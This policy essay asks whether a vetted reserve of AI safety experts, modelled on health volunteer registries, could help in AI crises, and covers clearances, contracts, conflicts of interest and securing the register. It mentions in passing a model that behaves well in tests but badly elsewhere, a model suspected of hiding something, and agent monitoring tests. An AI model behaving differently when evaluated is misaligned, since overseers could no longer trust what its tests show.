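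None of the three tiers includes access to internal records or an unpublished risk report. METR got those through its own agreements with Anthropic.

### Whether one company accepts another's checks

Anthropic doesn't automatically transfer approval between accounts, so an employer with two organisation accounts has to apply for each one. According to its instructions, Anthropic accepts industry certificates, accreditations and membership of professional bodies as evidence. The instructions don't list approval by another AI company or mention a shared register of checked researchers.

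One researcher described trying to join both cyber programs in a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. He worked for a large company and said Anthropic had verified him instantly. When he applied to OpenAI as an individual, he passed its outside identity check, but OpenAI still told him it couldn't verify him or that his account was ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the matter. He suspected a software fault, and a single complaint can't show how often this happens. But Anthropic's approval didn't help him with OpenAI, and neither did a shared register, if the companies have one.

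METR has had more success in gaining access to several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside those companies. In March a METR employee finished a three-week test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October METR published the results of a similar test at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's record at one company may well help it gain access to the next, but each company still decides what METR may see.

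## Does the case for health registries carry over to AI?

The argument for checking AI experts before an emergency, as states check health volunteers, needs six premises:

1. Checking people causes much of the delay before they can start work.
2. Planners know in advance what to check, and somebody can confirm it.
3. What they confirm is still true when the emergency comes.
4. The host will rely on a check that somebody else made.
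5. The people on the list will be free when the call comes.
6. The checks identify the people who would do serious harm.

Health registries are useful even though they don't fully satisfy these premises either. A weak premise makes an AI reserve less valuable, but not necessarily worthless. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the government's planned reserve "novel and untested", which is fair. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from health care and from the few outsiders AI companies already admit.

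### Does checking cause the delay?

In 2020 New York checked licences automatically, yet most of its volunteers had no assignment weeks later. A smaller program that June, which gave Massachusetts hospitals two weeks of video access to intensive care specialists in other states, ran into different obstacles. Ludy, Drainoni and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Prototype Regional Disaster Teleconsultation System*, report that 66 specialists were eligible, 27 answered the invitation and 10 finished the preparations. The preparations included getting a temporary Massachusetts licence, arranging liability cover if their own didn't apply, and testing their equipment. Seven hospitals were interested, but only four completed their paperwork in time.

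Doctors at those hospitals then made 50 test calls, and 11 worked. About half of the failures involved a routing error at one hospital, and others came from firewalls or computers without cameras. Nobody called about a real patient. An AI expert who arrives at a company will also need accounts, suitable computers and a contract, even with a perfect record of her qualifications.

But the checks can take far longer in AI than in health care. A clerk can look up a medical licence in minutes, whereas the government currently projects an average of 146 days for a Top Secret clearance, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Contracts are slow too. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that a new contract for specialists generally takes several months or more, while an order under an existing contract takes a few weeks to two months.

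Suppose a clearance takes 146 days, a new contract takes 120, and an order under an existing contract takes 30. Suppose also that officials work on the clearance and the contract at the same time.

| Arranged before the crisis | Wait once the crisis begins | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146 days | |
| Contract only | 146 days | None |
| Clearance only | 120 days | 26 days |
| Both | 30 days | 116 days |

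A government that cleared its experts in advance but left the contract for later would save less than a quarter of the time it could. The same is true if it hires the experts as temporary employees and the hiring paperwork takes as long as the contract does here.

Checking people in advance saves much less time when the work involves no government secrets. For example, Anthropic aims to decide on an individual security researcher's application for its lowest tier of access within two days. The premise that advance checks save time is therefore strong for classified work but weak for most other work.

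### Can anybody confirm an AI expert's skill?

A nursing board sets a standard and keeps a record of who has met it. AI safety research has no such board, and one would be hard to set up because researchers disagree about how to measure some of the dangers they study. The skills needed also depend on the crisis, and someone excellent in one field may be of little use in another. The institute outlined seven kinds of AI crisis and sorted experts into eight groups, such as people who test models, people who secure hardware and people who investigate tampered data.

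A government licence isn't essential, though. States that don't license X-ray technologists rely on a private body's certificate, and Anthropic accepts industry certificates from security testers. AI safety researchers could show their skill in other ways until they have a similar certificate.

Published work is the easiest evidence to check, since anyone can read it. But a paper with 20 authors doesn't show who did what, and an AI model may have done much of the work. Companies also keep a lot of their best safety work private. A list that relied on publications would favour academics over the engineers who have dealt with a misbehaving model.

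Employers know more about a volunteer's work. The highest level for health volunteers already depends on confirmation from a hospital, and an AI company could similarly confirm that someone led the safety tests on a particular model. Asking about specific work would be better than asking for a general recommendation, because an employer may praise someone it wants to be rid of, or understate the abilities of someone it can't spare. An independent researcher may have no employer to ask, but organisations that have used her work could confirm what she did.

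Practical tests would fill some of the gaps. An examiner could give applicants a day to find a hidden flaw in a model, or to work out from records what happened in a simulated break-in. Applicants should be free to use AI agents if they would use them in a real emergency. Specialists would have to write and mark the tests, since many federal hiring teams know little about AI. They would also have to write new tests often, because old questions leak.

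Imperfect evidence is much more useful when combined. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants could do the work, and that a test passes 90 per cent of those who could and 10 per cent of those who couldn't. It passes 180 able people and 80 others, so nearly a third of those who pass couldn't do the work. If an employer's reference is equally accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the test's, 162 able people and only 8 others pass both. Requiring both leaves out 38 able people. Real references and tests would probably share some mistakes, for instance by both favouring people who explain themselves well.

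Mendlovic and colleagues write that many physicians on Israel's registry of foreign physicians couldn't get a temporary licence, mostly because they came from places without accessible online records, such as Russia and some Asian countries. Some of them were presumably excellent, but officials insisted on evidence they could confirm. An AI reserve would probably lose good researchers who work alone or in secret for the same reason.

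### How long does the result stay true?

A nurse who was competent in January is almost certainly still competent in October, but an AI researcher's knowledge can go out of date within months as companies replace their models and the methods for testing them. AI agents now do much of the engineering at the leading companies, so a reservist's own programming may matter less than her ability to direct agents and notice when their work is wrong. A test from two years ago might therefore have measured the wrong skill.

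Disaster workers are rechecked too infrequently for the same schedule to work for an AI reserve. The European Union keeps a pool of teams and experts for disasters, and guidelines from the Civil Protection Knowledge Network (2025) require a new assessment after at most five years if a country wants to register them again. Hardly any of today's AI safety tests existed five years ago. Even in the six months between checks on American health volunteers, developers could release several new models.

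But only some of what a registry checks about a person goes out of date quickly. Her identity doesn't change, and neither does the fact that she once led a difficult investigation. General skills, such as designing a fair experiment or preserving evidence after a break-in, last for years. The main thing that needs frequent checking is her knowledge of particular models and tools. The two highest levels for health volunteers depend on current clinical work, and current work would be a reasonable sign in AI too, because someone who tests new models every week is probably up to date.

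Volunteers' employment needs checking more often than their skills. A researcher who moves from a university to an AI company keeps her skills, but she may gain a financial interest in the next crisis. A reserve could require her to report the move before her new job starts, instead of waiting for the next review.

A list of human experts could still be useful even if AI can soon do their work, though the list might well be shorter. If a company suspects that its model is hiding something, it can't safely leave the whole investigation to copies of that model. It will want help from people, or at least from other models that people have good reason to trust.

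### Will the host accept somebody else's check?

Hospitals still make their own decisions about volunteers a state has checked, and federal agencies can take weeks or months to accept one another's clearances. An AI company has further reasons for caution, because a visiting expert might work for a rival and what she learns could be worth a great deal of money. The institute expected disagreements over who would direct such experts and when a competitor's staff could see a company's intellectual property.

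Israel licensed volunteer physicians to work at a single hospital. The hospital asked for the kind of specialist it needed, and the health ministry confirmed the volunteer's credentials and issued the licence, generally for six months. About 40 hospitals and other facilities took volunteers on these terms. They seem to have been comfortable with the ministry's checks because they could choose whom to take and could end the arrangement early.

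The comparison is limited because Israel's ministry had the power to license physicians, while nobody outside an AI company can access its unreleased models without permission. Companies do give outsiders access on agreed terms, as Anthropic did with METR. Small Wars Journal also describes an arrangement between the National Security Agency and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help test and secure commercial models for national security work.

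Letting the host choose is also risky. A company may have much more to fear from an evaluator who finds its model unsafe than a hospital has from a volunteer nurse. By October 2026 OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, but the concern applies to visiting experts too. If a company alone decides who may investigate an accident, it can leave out its critics. An agreement could let the company refuse people for specific reasons, such as working for a rival, and have someone else judge whether the reason was genuine.

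### Will the experts be free?

The people who best understand advanced models work for a few companies. In a serious AI crisis, those companies would be checking their own systems and would want their staff to help. A hurricane doesn't affect most of the country's hospitals, but a flaw in a widely used model could worry every AI company at once.

Some employers are willing to lend people. About 20 technology companies, including Meta, Oracle, Palantir and xAI, had agreed by December 2025 to let staff serve temporary terms in the government's Tech Force, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). But that program mainly recruits people early in their careers, and a company can plan around a long leave of absence much more easily than it can give up a senior safety researcher by the next morning.

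The institute pointed out that a company whose model was involved in a crisis might want to join the response, since this could limit damage to its reputation. Some of the best-informed people would then be available, but the government would have to treat their advice with care. University and nonprofit researchers are more likely to be both available and independent, as are people who recently left the companies, provided they no longer own shares.

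If AI reservists responded at the same rates as health volunteers in Vermont and Mississippi, a reserve of 500 would supply 75 to 110 people. Dividing them evenly among the institute's eight skill groups would leave only about 9 to 14 in each, before anyone removed those with a conflict of interest. AI reservists might respond at higher rates because the government would select them more carefully and could pay them, but nobody will know until the government holds a drill.

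Volunteers' interest also fades. Registrations in Israel peaked in the first 72 hours, and Mendlovic and colleagues found it hard to keep people engaged when the registry had far more volunteers than the hospitals needed. An AI reserve of 100 people who attend exercises could be more useful than one of 5,000 who signed up after a frightening news story.

### Do the checks find the dangerous people?

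Checks on health volunteers mainly guard against incompetence. An unqualified volunteer can kill a patient, but the harm usually stops when the hospital sends him home. In an AI reserve, a volunteer who copies a model's weights can do harm long after she has left. Checking her skills would not prevent this, since she may be a very good researcher, and skill would help her choose what to take and hide the theft.

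Security clearances are a closer precedent than health registries, because investigators look for debts, foreign ties and dishonesty as well as crimes. But investigators can only study a person's past, and someone may start selling secrets or give in to threats years after an honest interview. A clearance also doesn't deal with ordinary divided loyalty. An engineer who would never help a foreign government might still tell her own employer what she had seen at a rival company.

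The three researchers who left OpenAI were insiders, whom the company had presumably checked before trusting them with sensitive information. If its account of them is right, the case shows that checking people before giving them access isn't enough. Its critics' account would instead show that people can disagree about whether someone is leaking secrets or exposing a danger, which no background check can settle in advance.

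The visiting expert may not be the main danger either, since AI models caused the damage in this year's accidents during security tests. If she brings her own AI agents, a check of her record doesn't cover what they might do on their own. The host would do better to supply the agents and limit what they can access.

This premise is the weakest of the six. Checks can reduce the risk of betrayal, but a host also has to restrict what each visitor can see and copy, no matter how good her record is.

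### Three cases

| | Evaluator called to a company | Government team after a theft of weights | Leading researcher who is not a US citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does checking cause the delay? | Partly, but agreeing terms may take longer | Yes, if the evidence is classified | For secret work, no amount of early checking is enough |
| Can somebody confirm the skill? | Yes, from her earlier evaluations | Partly, since security skills have certificates but few people have handled such a theft | Yes, from papers, employers and tests |
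| Does the result last? | For months, until models change | Investigative skills last, but knowledge of the model dates | As long as anyone else's |
| Will the host accept it? | If the company agreed beforehand | The agency may, but the company also has to cooperate | A company may, while an agency can offer only limited access |
| Is the person free? | Probably, unless several companies call at once | Those who know most work for the victim | It depends on the employer, and perhaps on a visa |
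| Do checks find the main danger? | Only partly, as she could leak what she sees | Only partly, as advisers may favour their employers | Only partly, as with citizens |

#### An evaluator and an unreleased model

Suppose a company finds that its newest model behaves well in tests but badly in a few internal tasks. It wants an outsider's opinion before release, so it calls an evaluator who works for a nonprofit. She has tested two of the company's earlier models, so it has little reason to doubt her skill.

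Her place on a national list would save the company very little time. The company already knows who she is, and she needs no clearance unless the tests involve classified information. But the parties have to agree which records she may read, whether she can use a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and what she may publish. Lawyers could easily spend weeks on these terms. If they had settled them a year earlier, she might start within a day or two.

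Health care offers little guidance on publication, because a volunteer nurse doesn't normally write a public report on the hospital. An AI evaluator may have to publish a report on the company, and her findings are much less useful to outsiders if the company can suppress them. METR's latest terms with Anthropic, which allow agreed redactions but give the company no veto, are a better model than anything in the health registries.

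A list would help more if the company had never met her or its usual evaluators were all busy. The company might then accept that somebody had confirmed her identity and seen her pass a test, and spend its own time on the risk of leaks.

#### A government team and stolen weights

Suppose that thieves copy the weights of an advanced model from a company's servers. Officials want to know how the thieves got in and what they could do with the model. Some of the evidence comes from spies, so anyone helping the officials investigate needs a security clearance. Applying for one after the theft would be far too late, which makes this the strongest case for checking people in advance.

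Choosing the team is harder. The draft rules for reservists would exclude the company's own engineers but not a rival's, though a criminal law might exclude some of the rival's engineers too. According to the institute, that law bars all federal employees, including temporary ones, from substantial work on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their outside employer's finances. Officials can sometimes grant a waiver, but deciding whether to do so takes time.

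Some experts might also hesitate because the work would restrict what they can do afterwards. A temporary employee who works substantially on such a matter can never represent anyone else before the government on it. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, perhaps out of caution, take this to mean that staff can't take part in the matter at all when they return to the university. A researcher who spent two weeks on the theft might then be unable to work on it for years.

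The team would probably include cleared academics and staff from national laboratories and contractors, with the company's engineers attending as its representatives. Contractors' staff are generally exempt from these rules, although agencies must still stop a contractor from gaining an unfair advantage. Some contractors already have clearances and government computers, so they could start sooner than almost anyone else if their contracts let an agency redirect them in a crisis.

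#### A leading researcher from abroad

The third person knows more than almost anyone about the kind of failure that has just happened. She lives in California but is a citizen of another country, so she can't get a clearance or join the reserve that the draft recruitment site described. Even if the government confirmed her skill, it still couldn't show her the secret evidence.

Israel used foreign physicians, but they needed permission to treat patients, not access to military secrets. Its example supports relaxing rules about qualifications more than rules about secrecy.

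She could still help in other ways. An AI company might invite her to examine its model if the work involved nothing classified, although her visa may tie her to one employer. An agency could give her the unclassified part of a problem, or ask her to design a test for cleared staff to run. She could do some of this by video. All ten specialists in the Massachusetts trial said they would join a national registry of remote experts. However, calls failed during the trial, which is a reason to test the connection first.

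She would do this work less well without the full evidence, and might miss a crucial detail. But the reserve would lose more by leaving her out completely. It could instead list her for unclassified work and state clearly what she isn't allowed to see.

### An arrangement that could work

The objections count against copying ESAR-VHP directly. They leave room for a smaller reserve whose members have practised with the organisations they would help.

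#### Graded levels

Sorting health volunteers into four levels reduces the work of checking them in an emergency and helps states match them to jobs, according to ASPR's *How do I sign up?*. An AI reserve could also use levels, but a single scale would not distinguish skill from trust.

An AI registry would be clearer if it graded skill and access separately and recorded conflicts of interest beside them. An entry might show that a researcher passed a practical test in model evaluation in June, that an employer confirmed her work on two models, that she has a Secret clearance, and that she can't advise on one named company. Health registries offer a precedent for grading evidence of skill, but not for grading access to secrets.

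#### Rechecks

California looks up its health volunteers' licences every day. An AI reserve could recheck clearances and employment nearly as often if other organisations' databases allowed it. It could also ask members to report new jobs and shareholdings immediately, and test their skills twice a year. No health registry has had to keep up with skills that change as fast as AI skills do, so the reserve would have to find out by trial how often to test them.

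#### Agreements with named hosts

The reserve could agree terms in advance with particular AI companies and agencies, as Florida and Louisiana did with other states after Hurricane Katrina. Each agreement would set out who could ask for a reservist, what she could see, whose computers she would use, who would pay, and who would be liable. It would also include the form of contract or appointment, so nobody would have to draft one in a crisis.

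The agreement should also say what activates it. Iserson explains that hospitals can draw on ESAR-VHP once a governor declares an emergency and mobilises the state's emergency managers. An AI company might discover a dangerous model months before any official declares an emergency. The agreement could let the company call for help itself, and a named government office could ask the company to accept help.

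Health care has no real precedent for a host that solely controls what is being investigated and has a financial reason to hide the result. Political disputes could also disrupt a reserve's work. The White House's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows exceptions for testing. A reserve would be safer if it had agreements with several companies, on terms that stayed in force through a contract dispute.

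#### Exercises

Medical Reserve Corps units in Colorado moved quickly to the Marshall Fire shelters because their members had spent months working together. In Israel, orientation was mostly informal for the first 18 months, until hospitals said they needed something more structured. The ministry then created a five-day course, with three days of teaching and two of shadowing hospital staff. Nearly 75 people applied for the 25 places on the pilot, and the ministry is considering longer shadowing in response to feedback on the pilot.

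AI reservists could likewise spend most of an exercise at the host, logging in with the accounts they would use in an emergency. They could take part in the joint exercises the White House memorandum already suggests, in which agencies and AI companies attack AI systems to find weaknesses. An exercise would also show who turns up, who works well with strangers and whose login fails.

#### A supervised start

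Hospitals let disaster volunteers start work under a colleague's supervision. In Israel, Mendlovic and colleagues found that foreign specialists settled in best when a hospital paired each one with a resident, a doctor in training who knew the language and the computer system. The residents also learned from the specialists. An AI company could pair a reservist with one of its engineers, start her on the least sensitive records and give her access to more as the work required.

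Supervision designed to prevent mistakes is less effective at preventing theft. A doctor can see a badly stitched wound, but an engineer sitting beside a visitor might not notice her copying a file. The company would have to make her work only on its own machines, block downloads and log what she and her AI agents do. Banks and intelligence agencies have more experience with such controls than hospitals do.

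### The cost and the danger of keeping a list

A reserve of 500 people would be cheap by government standards. Top Secret clearances for everyone would cost at least $2.5 million. Two three-day exercises a year would take 3,000 days of experts' time, or $3 million a year if the government paid $1,000 a day. Some reservists earn much more than that, so their employers would bear part of the cost. Exercises would soon cost more than the clearances, and a government that wanted to save money would be tempted to cancel them and keep only the list, which is the least useful part of the arrangement.

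The list would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Much of the information on it would already be public, since researchers publish papers and describe their jobs online. But it would add who had a clearance, who would respond to which kind of attack, and perhaps who had money invested in which company. A spy could use it to decide whom to recruit, threaten or hack. The institute suggested that the physical safety of AI experts might need more study.

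An attacker could also use the list during a crisis. Reservists would be expecting an urgent message from the government, so a false call-up would be an effective way to get them to open a harmful file or give away a password. Someone could also arrive at a company under a real reservist's name. Reservists and companies would both need a way to confirm a call-up without relying on the email address in the register.

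OPM, which is setting up the reserve, has a poor history with such records. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation files on about 21.5 million people, and American officials suspected China. The main investigating agency is now part of the Defense Department, so OPM would not necessarily hold the reservists' full files. More recently, the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) found it unclear whether everyone who could read replies to the agency's government-wide email system had the right clearance for potentially classified information. That finding concerns email rather than a register of experts, but it is a reason to ask who could open the register before adding anyone to it.

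Members face other risks to their privacy. ASPR assures health volunteers that only authorised staff can see their details and that they can leave the registry at any time. AI reservists should have the same rights, but the government would probably keep their clearance files after they left. A researcher might also worry that her employer would learn about a failed test, or that officials would use the list to find her and pressure her for some other purpose. These risks might deter people with the most to lose from applying.

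A short central index seems better than letting each company and university keep its own list. A thief who stole one of the separate lists would get fewer names, but officials would have to telephone dozens of organisations in a crisis, and several agencies might count on the same person without knowing it. The index would hold names, skill grades, conflicts of interest and a secure way to contact each person. The agencies that did the background investigations could keep those files, and hosts could see an entry only when they asked for that kind of expert.

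The index would also have to work when networks are down. ASPR warns that a disaster can cut hospitals off from the bodies that confirm credentials, and a cyberattack could do the same to an AI reserve. Somebody would therefore have to keep an encrypted copy offline, update it often, and guard it as carefully as the original.
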